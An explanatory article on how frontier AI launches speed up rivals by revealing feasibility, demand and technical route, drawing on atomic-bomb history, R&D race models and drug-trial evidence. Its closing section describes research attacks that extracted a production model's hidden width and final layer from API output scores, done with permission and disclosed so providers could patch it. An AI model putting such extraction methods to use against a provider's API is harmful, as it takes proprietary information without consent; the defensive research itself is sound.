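# How a frontier AI release speeds up rivals by showing what is possible

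## What a demonstration gives away when no method is published

In AI development, a demonstration effect occurs when rivals speed up because they learn that a capability exists, apart from any method, code or model they obtain. They usually learn this from the launch of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time of its release. Even if the company publishes nothing about how it built the model, its competitors now know the capability is possible and may change how they spend their money and their researchers' time.

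OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched o1 on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, with a single attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had solved 12%. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) and with more time spent on each answer.

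On the morning of 13 September, a researcher at a competing laboratory knew that a language model could do contest mathematics at this level, roughly what sort of training had produced the result, and that spending more on that training had so far kept improving the results. The researcher did not know which problems OpenAI had trained on, how it had scored the model's attempts or how much computation it had used. OpenAI also withheld the model's raw reasoning, showing users only a summary, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons.

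Rivals could check part of this themselves, because anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription could use o1-preview, which OpenAI released that day. It was weaker than the o1 model behind the headline figures, but it solved about 45% of the AIME problems at one attempt, enough to confirm that a large jump had happened. Competitors had to take OpenAI's word for the further improvement to 74%.

### Some terms

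Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

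In January 2025, four months after the o1 launch, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). A pretrained model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked whether each attempt had the right final answer and followed the required format. The procedure then compared each attempt's score with the group's average and adjusted the model's weights in favour of the attempts that scored above average. The model had no human-written reasoning to copy at this stage, but its AIME accuracy still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also gave the number of training steps, the learning rate and the name of the starting model, and put the finished weights online. OpenAI had withheld this kind of detail in September, though its own method may have differed.

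Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to reason before it answers, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A model uses more of it when it writes a longer chain of reasoning, or when its operators run it many times on the same question. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% by ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function.

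Most customers use frontier models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the developer's computers and get text back. The model's weights stay with the developer, so a rival who buys access can study how the model behaves but doesn't get a copy of it.

### Other ways a capability spreads

A demonstration with no published method changes only what rivals believe is possible and worth doing. Most other ways of catching up give them something more concrete. They can learn a method from a published paper or get the model itself from released weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's outputs, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to produce several smaller reasoning models. Rivals can also profit from a leak, steal files, or hire a competitor's staff, who bring what they remember.

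In practice, the effect of a demonstration is hard to separate from the other ways rivals learn from a release. A launch makes those other routes more attractive, because rivals have more reason to pay a premium for the engineers behind a technique once they know it works. Developers also often release several things at once. *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, reported that some Chinese laboratories with top-tier models had begun their foundation-model work only after DeepSeek-R1, and that many Chinese companies needed about six months to come near the best openly available models. The timing suggests a strong demonstration effect, but DeepSeek had also released the model's weights and published its method, and the timing is not enough to tell which of the three was responsible.

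The size of a demonstration effect is its counterfactual acceleration, or how many months sooner a rival reaches the capability than it would have without the demonstration. This can be zero. If a rival was already most of the way there through its own work, its launch is a case of parallel discovery, even if it comes soon after the leader's.

### Feasibility, demand and route

A launch can carry three sorts of information, and a rival may act on any of them.

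- Feasibility information is news that a capability is achievable at all with roughly known means. Example: a language model can solve most of an AIME paper.
- Demand information is news that users, customers or the state value a capability enough to pay for it. Example: the public rush to ChatGPT after November 2022 showed rivals that a general-purpose chatbot had a mass market.
- Route information is a hint about which technical approach produced the capability, without the full method. Example: OpenAI's remark that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning.

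Launches differ in what they reveal. Several competitors already had the kind of model behind ChatGPT, so its launch mostly showed them how much demand there was. The o1 launch was valuable for showing what was feasible and by what route, and outsiders picked up the route at once. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison read o1 as a specialised extension of "think step by step" prompting, a trick introduced in a May 2022 paper. A writer for the education company DeepLearning.AI similarly concluded in *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* that combining reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning solves problems that are generally hard for language models. Both worked without inside knowledge, using the launch post and a weaker model that any paying subscriber could try.

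Information about which route worked is hard to separate from method, and any line between them is partly a matter of convention. The useful test is whether the rival still has to do the research. A laboratory that knows only that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning works can narrow its search a great deal, but it must still find its own training problems, scoring rules and settings.

### The secret of the atomic bomb

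People made this argument about nuclear weapons within weeks of Hiroshima. In the autumn of 1945, Time's *International Heads Up* printed a statement by the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group of bomb project veterans. They wrote that the greatest secret about the bomb had been that it could be built successfully. The explosion revealed that. They said the Smyth Report, the War Department's public account of the project, had also given away "the most essential secret" by showing "along what road the development has to move". They expected other countries to have bombs in two to five years.

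Thorfin Hogness, who had directed the chemistry division of the project's Chicago laboratory, repeated the point that November in the University of Chicago Magazine. He also wrote that before the bombing, some of the scientists had wanted the United States never to set the bomb off, even as an experiment, because other governments might then assume the project had failed and not try to build a bomb themselves. Their colleagues replied that the secret would get out anyway, that the government had to account for two billion dollars, and that it could not get funding for further work without public support.

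In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of a 1950s book, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the most useful thing a codebreaker can know about a message is that it is not gibberish. In the same way, he argued, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, not a measurement. Wiener thought that the one secret the United States might have kept was that an atomic bomb was possible, and that once this was known, scientists anywhere in the world could repeat the work in a few years.

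In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes feasibility as "just a single bit of information". But before 1945, governments did not know even the order of magnitude of the resources a bomb would take, or whether the work would last years or decades. They hesitated to commit to a project that might yield nothing. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union scaled up its programme immediately afterwards. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that American officials had also stopped asking whether such a bomb was possible and were asking how long another country would need to build one.

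The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima and well inside the Chicago group's range. This is much weaker evidence for a demonstration effect than it looks, because the Soviets were also stealing the method. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos from 1944, confessed in January 1950 to passing them top secret information on weapon design, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). He was one of several spies. Igor Kurchatov, head of the Soviet programme, noted in 1944 that the latest batch of documents he had reviewed ran to about 3,000 pages. Ord reports that historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, largely because they learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Even their belief that a bomb was feasible came partly from spies, who had reported by early 1942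 that the Americans, British and Germans were all working on one.

The time other countries took to build a bomb weakens Wiener's claim. Every government had the same proof in August 1945, but Britain, which had taken part in the American project, did not test a bomb until 1952, France until 1960 and China until 1964. Hogness had foreseen that industrial capacity and technical expertise would be the limits for other countries, and he thought that even giving them the basic science might not bring their first bomb forward by a day. The historian of science Steven Shapin similarly writes that Hiroshima revealed that others could make a bomb if they had the Americans' knowledge and resources. Proof that something is possible helps those with the resources to act on it, which in AI mainly means companies and states with large amounts of computing hardware and people who know how to use it.

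### Bostrom's information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced terms for these worries that writers on AI still use. He defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He sorts these hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, from which a well-prepared developer can work out the details. Bostrom counts demonstrations as idea hazards, with the nuclear bomb as his example, and observes that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to try to copy it and succeed.

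An attention hazard can arise even when everyone already has the information. An adversary could try countless things, most of which lead nowhere, so pointing out a promising one saves a lot of searching. o1 is a fairly good example. When it launched in September 2024, step-by-step prompting was two years old and reinforcement learning was far older, but the launch gave research directors with many possible projects a strong reason to prioritize combining the two.

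Bostrom also warns that hiding an idea can draw attention to it, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. Ord gives two examples. In 1940, Soviet scientists concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to disappear from journals. Later, the American authorities removed a sentence about reactor poisoning, a technical problem they had meant to keep secret, from the second release of the Smyth Report. The Soviets compared the two versions line by line, noticed the missing sentence and learned that the problem was important. OpenAI's decision to hide o1's raw reasoning may have had a similar but smaller effect, although the benchmark scores had already made the reasoning look valuable.

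Bostrom's typology has two limits when applied to AI. It catalogues ways information could do harm but explicitly leaves aside how common or serious those harms are, so the existence of a category is no evidence that a given launch sped anyone up. And a faster rival is a hazard only if the speed itself does damage. Bostrom uses military research to sketch how it might. If a leader cannot keep its secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy, developing new generations faster does not widen the lead and only moves both sides sooner to more destructive weapons. The AI counterpart is acceleration risk, the risk that a release makes AI development faster or more competitive in ways that reduce safety.

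Six launches between 2020 and 2026 show how widely developers have differed in what they handed over along with the demonstration.

| Date | Model and developer | What the developer showed | What outsiders could obtain at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | One pretrained model handling many language tasks from a few examples in the prompt | A detailed paper, then limited API access; no weights |
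| November 2022 | ChatGPT, OpenAI | A general-purpose chatbot | Free use on the web; no full method, no weights |
| February 2024 | Sora, OpenAI | Video of up to a minute from a written description | Sample clips and an outline of the approach; no public access |
| September 2024 | o1, OpenAI | Large gains in mathematics, science and coding from reasoning before answering | Use of the weaker o1-preview; no full method, no weights, no raw reasoning |
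| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | Strong reasoning from reinforcement learning | Paper and weights |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Published results; access for selected organisations only |

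## How proof of possibility changes a rival's decision to invest

A launch speeds up a rival only if the rival then does something it would not otherwise have done, and for a frontier model that usually means committing a great deal of money. Economists write the choice as a bet. A company invests when

p × V > c

Here p is the company's own estimate of the probability that the project will succeed. V is the prize, or what success would earn before subtracting the project's cost. The company pays that cost, c, whether or not the project works. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) uses nearly the same formula for drug companies, except that the expected gain must also beat the company's other uses for the money.

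In a hypothetical example, a laboratory is deciding whether to spend $1.5bn on building a new kind of model. It puts its chance of success at 0.2 and the payoff from success at $5bn. The expected payoff is 0.2 × $5bn = $1bn, so the laboratory expects to lose $0.5bn and doesn't start. Then a competitor launches such a model. The laboratory raises its estimated chance of success to 0.9, because it could still botch the work, and lowers the payoff to $2.5bn, because it will arrive second. Despite the smaller payoff, the project is now worth starting, since the expected payoff is 0.9 × $2.5bn = $2.25bn, an expected gain of $0.75bn.

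This laboratory breaks even with a follower's prize of $1.5bn ÷ 0.9, or about $1.67bn. That is a third of the original prize, so the competitor's release could reduce the prize by almost two thirds and the laboratory would still invest. But the demonstration has to be convincing. With a follower's prize of $2.5bn, the laboratory needs to believe its chance of success is above 0.6, and a benchmark score that nobody outside can check might not persuade it.

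Evidence of demand changes how much a rival expects to earn, rather than whether it thinks the product can be built. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a laboratory is 90% sure it could build a chatbot for $1.5bn but expects the product to earn only $1.5bn if it succeeds. It would lose $0.15bn on average. A competitor's chatbot then attracts an enormous number of users, and the laboratory raises its estimate of what a second entrant could earn to $2.5bn. The project is now worth $0.75bn on average, although the laboratory's estimate of its chance of success is still 90%. ChatGPT, whose launch led rival companies to redirect their spending, was closer to this case than to the previous one.

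### The value of knowing which route works

Information about which approach works lowers a rival's research costs and brings its finishing date forward. Suppose four approaches look equally promising, only one works, and a laboratory needs six months to test each. If it tries them in turn, it is equally likely to finish after 6, 12, 18 or 24 months, an average of 15. If a launch rules out two of the approaches that don't work, the laboratory will finish after 6 or 12 months, an average of 9. This saves six months on average, though the laboratory still has to research the remaining approaches itself.

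The hint also saves money. If the search costs $0.1bn a month, the average cost falls from $1.5bn to $0.9bn. At a 0.9 chance of success, the smallest prize that justifies the search falls from $1.67bn to $1bn. A richer laboratory might save no time, because it could run all four approaches at once and finish in six months with or without the hint. The hint would still save it the $1.2bn it would have spent on two dead ends.

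Competitors' failed attempts can narrow the search in the same way, if other firms learn of them. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that choose between an established research method and an unproven one, and can see what the other is trying. The longer either firm works on the unproven method without a result, the less both believe in it. AI laboratories see much less of each other's failures than these firms do, so they learn more from a launch than they would if every laboratory published its failures.

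Proof of possibility also changes how a laboratory should interpret its own failures. Suppose a laboratory starts with a 20% belief that one of its four approaches will work. After three failures, the chance that the fourth will work is only about 6%, and stopping would be sensible. But if the laboratory has seen a competitor succeed and is sure the competitor used one of the four, it knows after three failures that the fourth must be right. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) describes how, without such proof, firms grow more pessimistic as time passes with no success, cut their research spending and may leave the race. A demonstration keeps this pessimism from building. This is probably much of what Wiener meant when he said that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is halfway there.

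### Rivals who do not respond

A laboratory's probability of success is the chance that the thing can be done at all, multiplied by the chance that this particular laboratory can do it if so. A demonstration raises the first chance to 1 and leaves the second roughly unchanged. In the example, the laboratory's probability of success rose from 0.2 to 0.9 because nearly all its doubt was about feasibility. Two other laboratories, facing the same cost and the same prizes, would have made the same decision after the launch as before it.

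| Laboratory (invented figures) | Chance of success, before and after | Expected gain before | Expected gain after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable but doubtful | 0.2, then 0.9 | −$0.5bn | +$0.75bn | Enters because of the launch |
| Already confident | 0.85, then 0.9 | +$2.75bn | +$0.75bn | Invests either way |
| Short of compute or talent | 0.07, then 0.3 | −$1.15bn | −$0.75bn | Stays out either way |

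The launch only hurts the confident laboratory, which learns almost nothing about feasibility and loses half its prize. If the follower's prize had been below $1.67bn, the launch would have made the laboratory stop. Krieger's model of drug development uses a related idea. It treats a company's belief as a weighted average of public evidence and the company's own test results, with the company's own results getting more weight as a project matures. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a race between an established firm and a startup that knows less about whether an innovation is feasible. The established firm has less to learn from watching its rival, and in one equilibrium the startup wins more often for that reason.

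The laboratory in the bottom row now knows that another laboratory can build such a system, much as most countries learned in August 1945 that another country could build an atomic bomb.

A laboratory might also already be using all its chips and researchers. It then can't spend more on a promising new project, at least until investors impressed by the competitor's launch offer it more money. It can still move people and chips between projects, but it has to compare the new project with the one it would drop. Such a laboratory may gain little from learning that a capability is feasible, but a hint about how it was achieved could show that half the laboratory's current effort is going into the wrong approach.

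### Waiting for someone else to go first

Several laboratories watch each other when deciding whether to invest, and each may prefer that another pay for the risky first attempt. Economists study this with models of strategic experimentation. In the basic model, a gambler chooses between a lever with a known payout and one with an unknown payout, and learns about the second only by pulling it. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends this problem to many players who can learn from one another's pulls. Information becomes a public good, so players are tempted to let others produce it. But a player may also experiment more now to bring forward other players' experiments, from which it will learn in turn. Later writers call this the encouragement effect.

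Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied a version in which good news comes all at once, which is closer to an AI launch. The risky activity is either good or worthless, and it is the same for all players. If it is good, breakthroughs come at random times, and they tend to come sooner when the players put in more effort. Each month without one makes everyone a little more pessimistic. Once any player has a breakthrough, everyone becomes certain that the activity is good and switches to it completely. One of the paper's examples is a group of oil companies considering an unexplored site, where the first discovery leads all of them to invest.

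The model also gives the point at which players should give up. If N players cooperate, they should keep experimenting until their belief that the risky activity is good falls to

p\* = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

where s is what a player earns per year from the safe activity, g is what it would earn on average from the risky one if that is good, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a single player working full time on a good risky activity has breakthroughs. With invented values of s = 1, g = 4 and μ = 1, a single firm should give up when its belief reaches 1/7, or about 14%. Five firms acting as one should carry on down to 1/19, or about 5%, because a breakthrough would benefit all five. But when the five act separately and follow the same strategy, Keller and colleagues show that they all stop at 14%, just as a lone firm would. Between 14% and 5% nobody experiments,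 although it would be worth it for the group.

This model predicts that laboratories in general will respond abruptly to a launch, including those that had dropped the idea. The response should be largest where everybody had been waiting. But if everybody is waiting, nobody in the model is still working on the problem, so somebody more optimistic than the rest has to make the breakthrough. That doesn't seem a serious difficulty for AI, where laboratories have often disagreed about which approaches were promising.

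A bigger difficulty is that one company's success in this model doesn't hurt the others, since each oil company can drill its own wells. Awaya and Krishna point out that firms in a winner-take-all race tend to invest more, not less, than would be best for them jointly. The market for AI models falls between these two cases, since several companies sell similar models and the first to release usually has an advantage.

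The pioneer may even gain from being copied. The encouragement effect disappears in the version by Keller and colleagues, because the pioneer learns everything it needs to know from the first breakthrough. According to *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), the effect operates only if others return to the risky activity and what they do there is valuable to the pioneer. Both conditions could hold for a company whose first reasoning model works but which doesn't know how far the method will go. Its rivals' follow-up models would help answer that question at their own expense.

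### Why a large lead can discourage

Older work on patent races suggests instead that a launch revealing a wide gap should make a distant rival ease off. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader in a race makes greater efforts than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race between two firms, with both working harder if the follower catches up.

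*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, presents the most extreme version, in which even a tiny head start can end the contest. Two firms chase one patent, and a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends only on how long it has been at work. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm, but not for two that both stay to the end. As the firms gain experience, the leader is the first to reach the point where continuing would be profitable even if its rival never quit. From then on the leader will certainly stay, so the follower would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out at the start to save the expense.

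The argument depends on the follower having no way to get ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that competition can survive if the research has two stages, since a firm that is behind may finish the first stage sooner by luck. It can also survive if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, which gives the follower time to catch up before the leader reacts. Both conditions hold to some extent in AI development. A laboratory that is behind on one generation of models can come out ahead on the next, and companies keep their current training runs private.

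In later models, a laggard has further reasons to keep going. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), firms keep the benefit of past research, and under some conditions the trailing firm works to catch up. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in the contest by relying on risky moves. An AI laboratory in that position might bet on an unusual architecture instead of repeating the leader's work more slowly. The launch would then speed up the laboratory's spending but not necessarily bring it to the demonstrated capability any sooner.

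The classic race models assume that every firm already knows how hard the problem is, so a rival's success can't show that it is solvable. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) drops that assumption. When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, a firm is discouraged to learn that it is further behind. But it also learns that the project may be easier than it thought, which Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be stronger. In the invented example, the capable but doubtful laboratory enters only if the follower's prize is above $1.67bn, because below that the loss of the prize outweighs the proof that the project is possible. Choi suggests that this could also help explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation instead of using it.

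This seems the most useful of the models for AI, because the response depends on how doubtful the rival was beforehand and how much of the market is left, both of which outsiders can at least try to estimate. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have encouraged more than discouraged the Chinese laboratories that reportedly began foundation-model work only after its release, although they had DeepSeek's weights and method as well as its example. All of these models leave out safety, since a company chooses whether to take part or how much to spend, but not how careful to be.

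A rival may also respond by doing less ambitious work. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can either develop a product with existing technology or first look for a better technology that would make development faster. When the search is moderately difficult, each firm searches until it learns that its rival has succeeded. It then develops the product with the existing technology, because the rival is likely to finish soon and only the first to finish earns anything. An AI laboratory behaving this way would respond to a competitor's research breakthrough by rushing out a product based on what it already had, which would slow the spread of the new technique.

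### Evidence from drug trials

Drug development is a good place to test these ideas because companies disclose a lot about their projects and failures. Krieger followed 10,639 projects, each consisting of one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. For each quarter, Krieger recorded whether a competitor's project had failed in the previous two quarters and whether the company then ended its own. Krieger compared these projects with others of the same age, for the same disease, that had no recent competitor failure.

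Companies dropped their own projects at a 109% higher rate after news that a competitor's drug had failed, if that drug treated the same disease with the same technology. Krieger counts two drugs as the same technology if they act on the same biological target in the same way. The rate rose by 17% if the failed drug used the same technology against a different disease. It did not change significantly, on average, if the failed drug treated the same disease with a different technology.

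The 109% is striking because the company had also just lost a competitor, which should have made its project more attractive. What it learned about the technology outweighed that advantage. Losing a competitor did matter in uncrowded markets, where companies became less likely to end their projects after a rival with a different technology failed. Krieger found no significant rise in terminations in the three quarters before a competitor's announcement, which suggests that companies were reacting to the announcement itself rather than to a common cause, such as bad news about a whole class of drugs.

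Some evidence also supports the idea that confident companies don't react. Krieger found no significant response to competitors' phase II failures among 3,195 projects already in phase III, the final and largest stage of testing. This could partly be because a phase II failure is less informative about a drug that has already passed that stage. An AI launch is more like the opposite case, because laboratories that are behind learn from one that is ahead.

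These are all failures, but a demonstration is a success, and *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, measured the effects of both. When the number of successful phase II trials of drugs with a similar mechanism rose by one standard deviation, the probability that a company would start its own phase II trial rose by 1.65 percentage points. A similar rise in successes by competing drugs for the same broad type of illness lowered that probability by 1.08 percentage points. These are the two opposing effects in Choi's model. Cambridge Judge Business School reports the same pattern in *Rival signals and project selection*, which covers 9,041 projects at the 15 pharmaceutical companies with the largest sales between 1999 and 2016. Signs that a rival's treatment might work were associated with more companies choosing a project, and signs of a crowded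 market with fewer.

The drug evidence probably understates how far an AI launch could move rivals in one respect, because a launch can also reveal demand. Krieger notes that demand for a treatment is fairly stable and predictable, so competitors learn about feasibility from a trial result but very little about whether anyone wants the product. The evidence may overstate the response in another respect, because a failed trial with a shared biological target is unusually specific news, and rivals can act on it simply by stopping. To act on a success, they must find the money, people and equipment to build something.

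Cunningham and colleagues also found signs of the waiting that the experimentation models predict. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration tightened its rules on publishing trial results. Companies published more, but the median phase II trial lengthened from about 700 days to about 900. The share of phase I trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. Other things could have slowed trials at the same time, so this before-and-after comparison is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that, from 2017 on, companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported. They seem to have been waiting to see their competitors' results.

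## What announcements, prices and API behaviour reveal about how a model was made

A laboratory that decides to follow a competitor still has to work out what to build. It can study the competitor's announcement, note the product's price and speed, and query it through the API. The announcement is often the most useful of these sources, despite being the vaguest.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1 and Sora

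OpenAI announced Sora, its video generator, in February 2024 and o1 seven months later. Each time it named the approach but withheld the details a rival would need to repeat the work.

| | o1 | Sora |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own chain of thought | A diffusion transformer working on small patches of compressed video |
| Evidence that more computation helps | Charts of AIME accuracy rising with training and test-time compute | The same clips at successive stages of training |
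| Examples | o1-preview's full reasoning on several problems | Many clips, including some failures |
| Withheld | Model size, architecture, training problems, scoring method, nearly all raw reasoning | Model size, sources of training data, amount of computation, implementation details |

OpenAI stated outright that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning had produced o1's gains, so rivals could be nearly certain of it. *o1 a technical primer*, a late-2024 post on the Alignment Forum, concluded that o1 was an ordinary pretrained model with extra training, so nobody needed to invent a new kind of network. OpenAI also wrote that the model had learned to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. One reader of the primer warned against relying on single sentences from marketing material. Another pointed out that the sample reasoning OpenAI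 had published showed these behaviours, with many uses of "wait" and "alternatively".

The pattern of o1's gains also hinted at how it was trained. The model improved most in mathematics, science and coding, while OpenAI's human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks. A commenter on the primer inferred that much of the training had used problems whose answers a program can check, and that guess has held up well.

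OpenAI left the numbers off the charts' compute axis, so the charts revealed less than they seemed to. Toby Ord later used the charts to estimate that a developer needs about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI objected that a chart without a scale can't support such an estimate. Without that scale, a rival couldn't tell from the charts what a given improvement would cost, which is the c in its investment decision.

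OpenAI's report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), was more specific. It described Sora as a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image or video by removing the noise step by step. Sora does this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. OpenAI first compresses a video, then cuts it into patches that each cover a small area for a short time. The transformer handles these patches much as a language model handles words. OpenAI also trained a separate model to write detailed captions for the training videos, and kept the videos at their original shapes and lengths instead of cropping them all to a standard size.

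OpenAI cited published work for most of these components, including a 2023 paper on diffusion transformers. DeepLearning.AI noted in *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* that researchers had already built transformers for video, diffusion models for video and diffusion transformers for images. Sora added strong evidence that the combination works well for video. A rival could be almost sure that the architecture would work and start from the cited papers, but would still have to find the data and computing power. By contrast, the o1 post named only a family of training methods, which left several quite different designs possible.

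### Estimating size from price and speed

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the hardware has to read the weights in use from memory and do arithmetic with them. Larger models are therefore slower and more expensive to run, so outsiders can try to estimate a model's size from its speed and price.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024), then at Epoch AI, estimated GPT-4o's size from its price. The estimate starts from the original GPT-4, which Erdil took to have 1.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. If price were proportional to size, GPT-4o would have a sixth as many parameters, or 300 billion.

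Erdil then took speed into account. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second to each user, against at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate model priced at $30. Using a cost model that put an H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, at $3 an hour, Erdil calculated the speeds and prices at which a company could serve GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it. A model about an eighth of GPT-4's size best matched GPT-4o's speed and price. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, an eighth is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion. Erdil added that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. The 1.8 trillion figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI left GPT-4's size out of its technical report.

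The profit margin is probably the largest source of error. A chip that costs $3 an hour and sells tokens at $10 per million has to produce 300,000 tokens an hour to break even, or about 83 per second across all its users (ignoring what customers pay for input). If the chip accounts for only a fifth of the price, it must be producing about 417 per second, and the model is probably much smaller. Outsiders see the same $10 price in both cases. Anthropic sold Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $15 per million tokens and served it at about 60 tokens per second. Erdil thought a very efficient operator might be able to serve even the full-sized GPT-4 at that price and speed without a loss, but still guessed that Sonnet had 400 billion parameters, largely on the assumption that Anthropic charged a significant markup.

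Several other things can distort the estimate:

- A company that sells below cost to win customers makes its model look smaller than it is.
- Providers process many users' requests together in a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. Bigger batches lower the cost per token but slow down each user. Price or speed alone can therefore mislead.
- A sparse or "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Price and speed mostly reflect that active part, and the whole model may be several times larger. The 671-billion-parameter model underneath DeepSeek-R1 is of this type.
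- Running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They still found about a factor of 3, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes them, after looking only at open models, to control for competition, and removing the fall in hardware prices. A model that costs a third as much as last year's may owe this to better engineering as much as to a smaller size.

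Price can also reflect what customers are willing to pay. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that approved users of Claude Mythos Preview would eventually pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated an analysis by Cyber Zen Heart, a popular Chinese technology account. The account took the price as a sign that Anthropic had opened a new tier above Opus, previously its top line, and that prices can rise when capabilities are strong enough. It calculated a 67% increase from Opus 4.6 prices of $15 and $75, but those look like the prices of earlier Opus models. If Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, Mythos was five times as expensive.

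This was mainly a judgement about Anthropic's commercial position. The analysis described the new tier as "larger than Opus", but based this on leaked documents, not the price. A high price could reflect a very large model, a shortage of chips or a lack of competitors. Because there was no public service, outsiders couldn't measure the model's speed to help distinguish these explanations.

### What API outputs gave away

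The most exact inferences have come from the numbers some APIs return along with the text. Before choosing each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. It computes these scores, often tens of thousands of them, from a much shorter internal list of numbers. The length of that list, called the model's width or hidden dimension, leaves a statistical pattern in the scores. In March 2024 two groups independently showed that outsiders could use this pattern to measure the width.

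In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They recovered the exact width of all five, and OpenAI confirmed the results. The older models ada, babbage and babbage-002 had widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536. At OpenAI's request, the researchers did not publish the widths of the other two, both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For ada and babbage, they also recovered the whole final layer of the network, up to a mathematical transformation, for less than $20.

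In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's width as between 4,600 and 4,650. They concluded that the true figure was probably 4,096, because errors could only inflate the measurement and developers traditionally choose powers of two. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about that many for each token, with more in total if it was a mixture of experts. Each inference is less certain than the one before. Even the rounding to a power of two is doubtful, because babbage-002's confirmed width, 1,536, isn't one.

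OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them of the problem, making such measurements harder or more expensive. The leak had probably done little for competitors anyway, because a model's width gives a rough idea of its size but does not reveal how the developer trained it. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. They see more value in using the outputs to audit providers, because the same trace can help show whether a company has fully retrained a model or only changed its hidden instructions, which rivals might also want to know.

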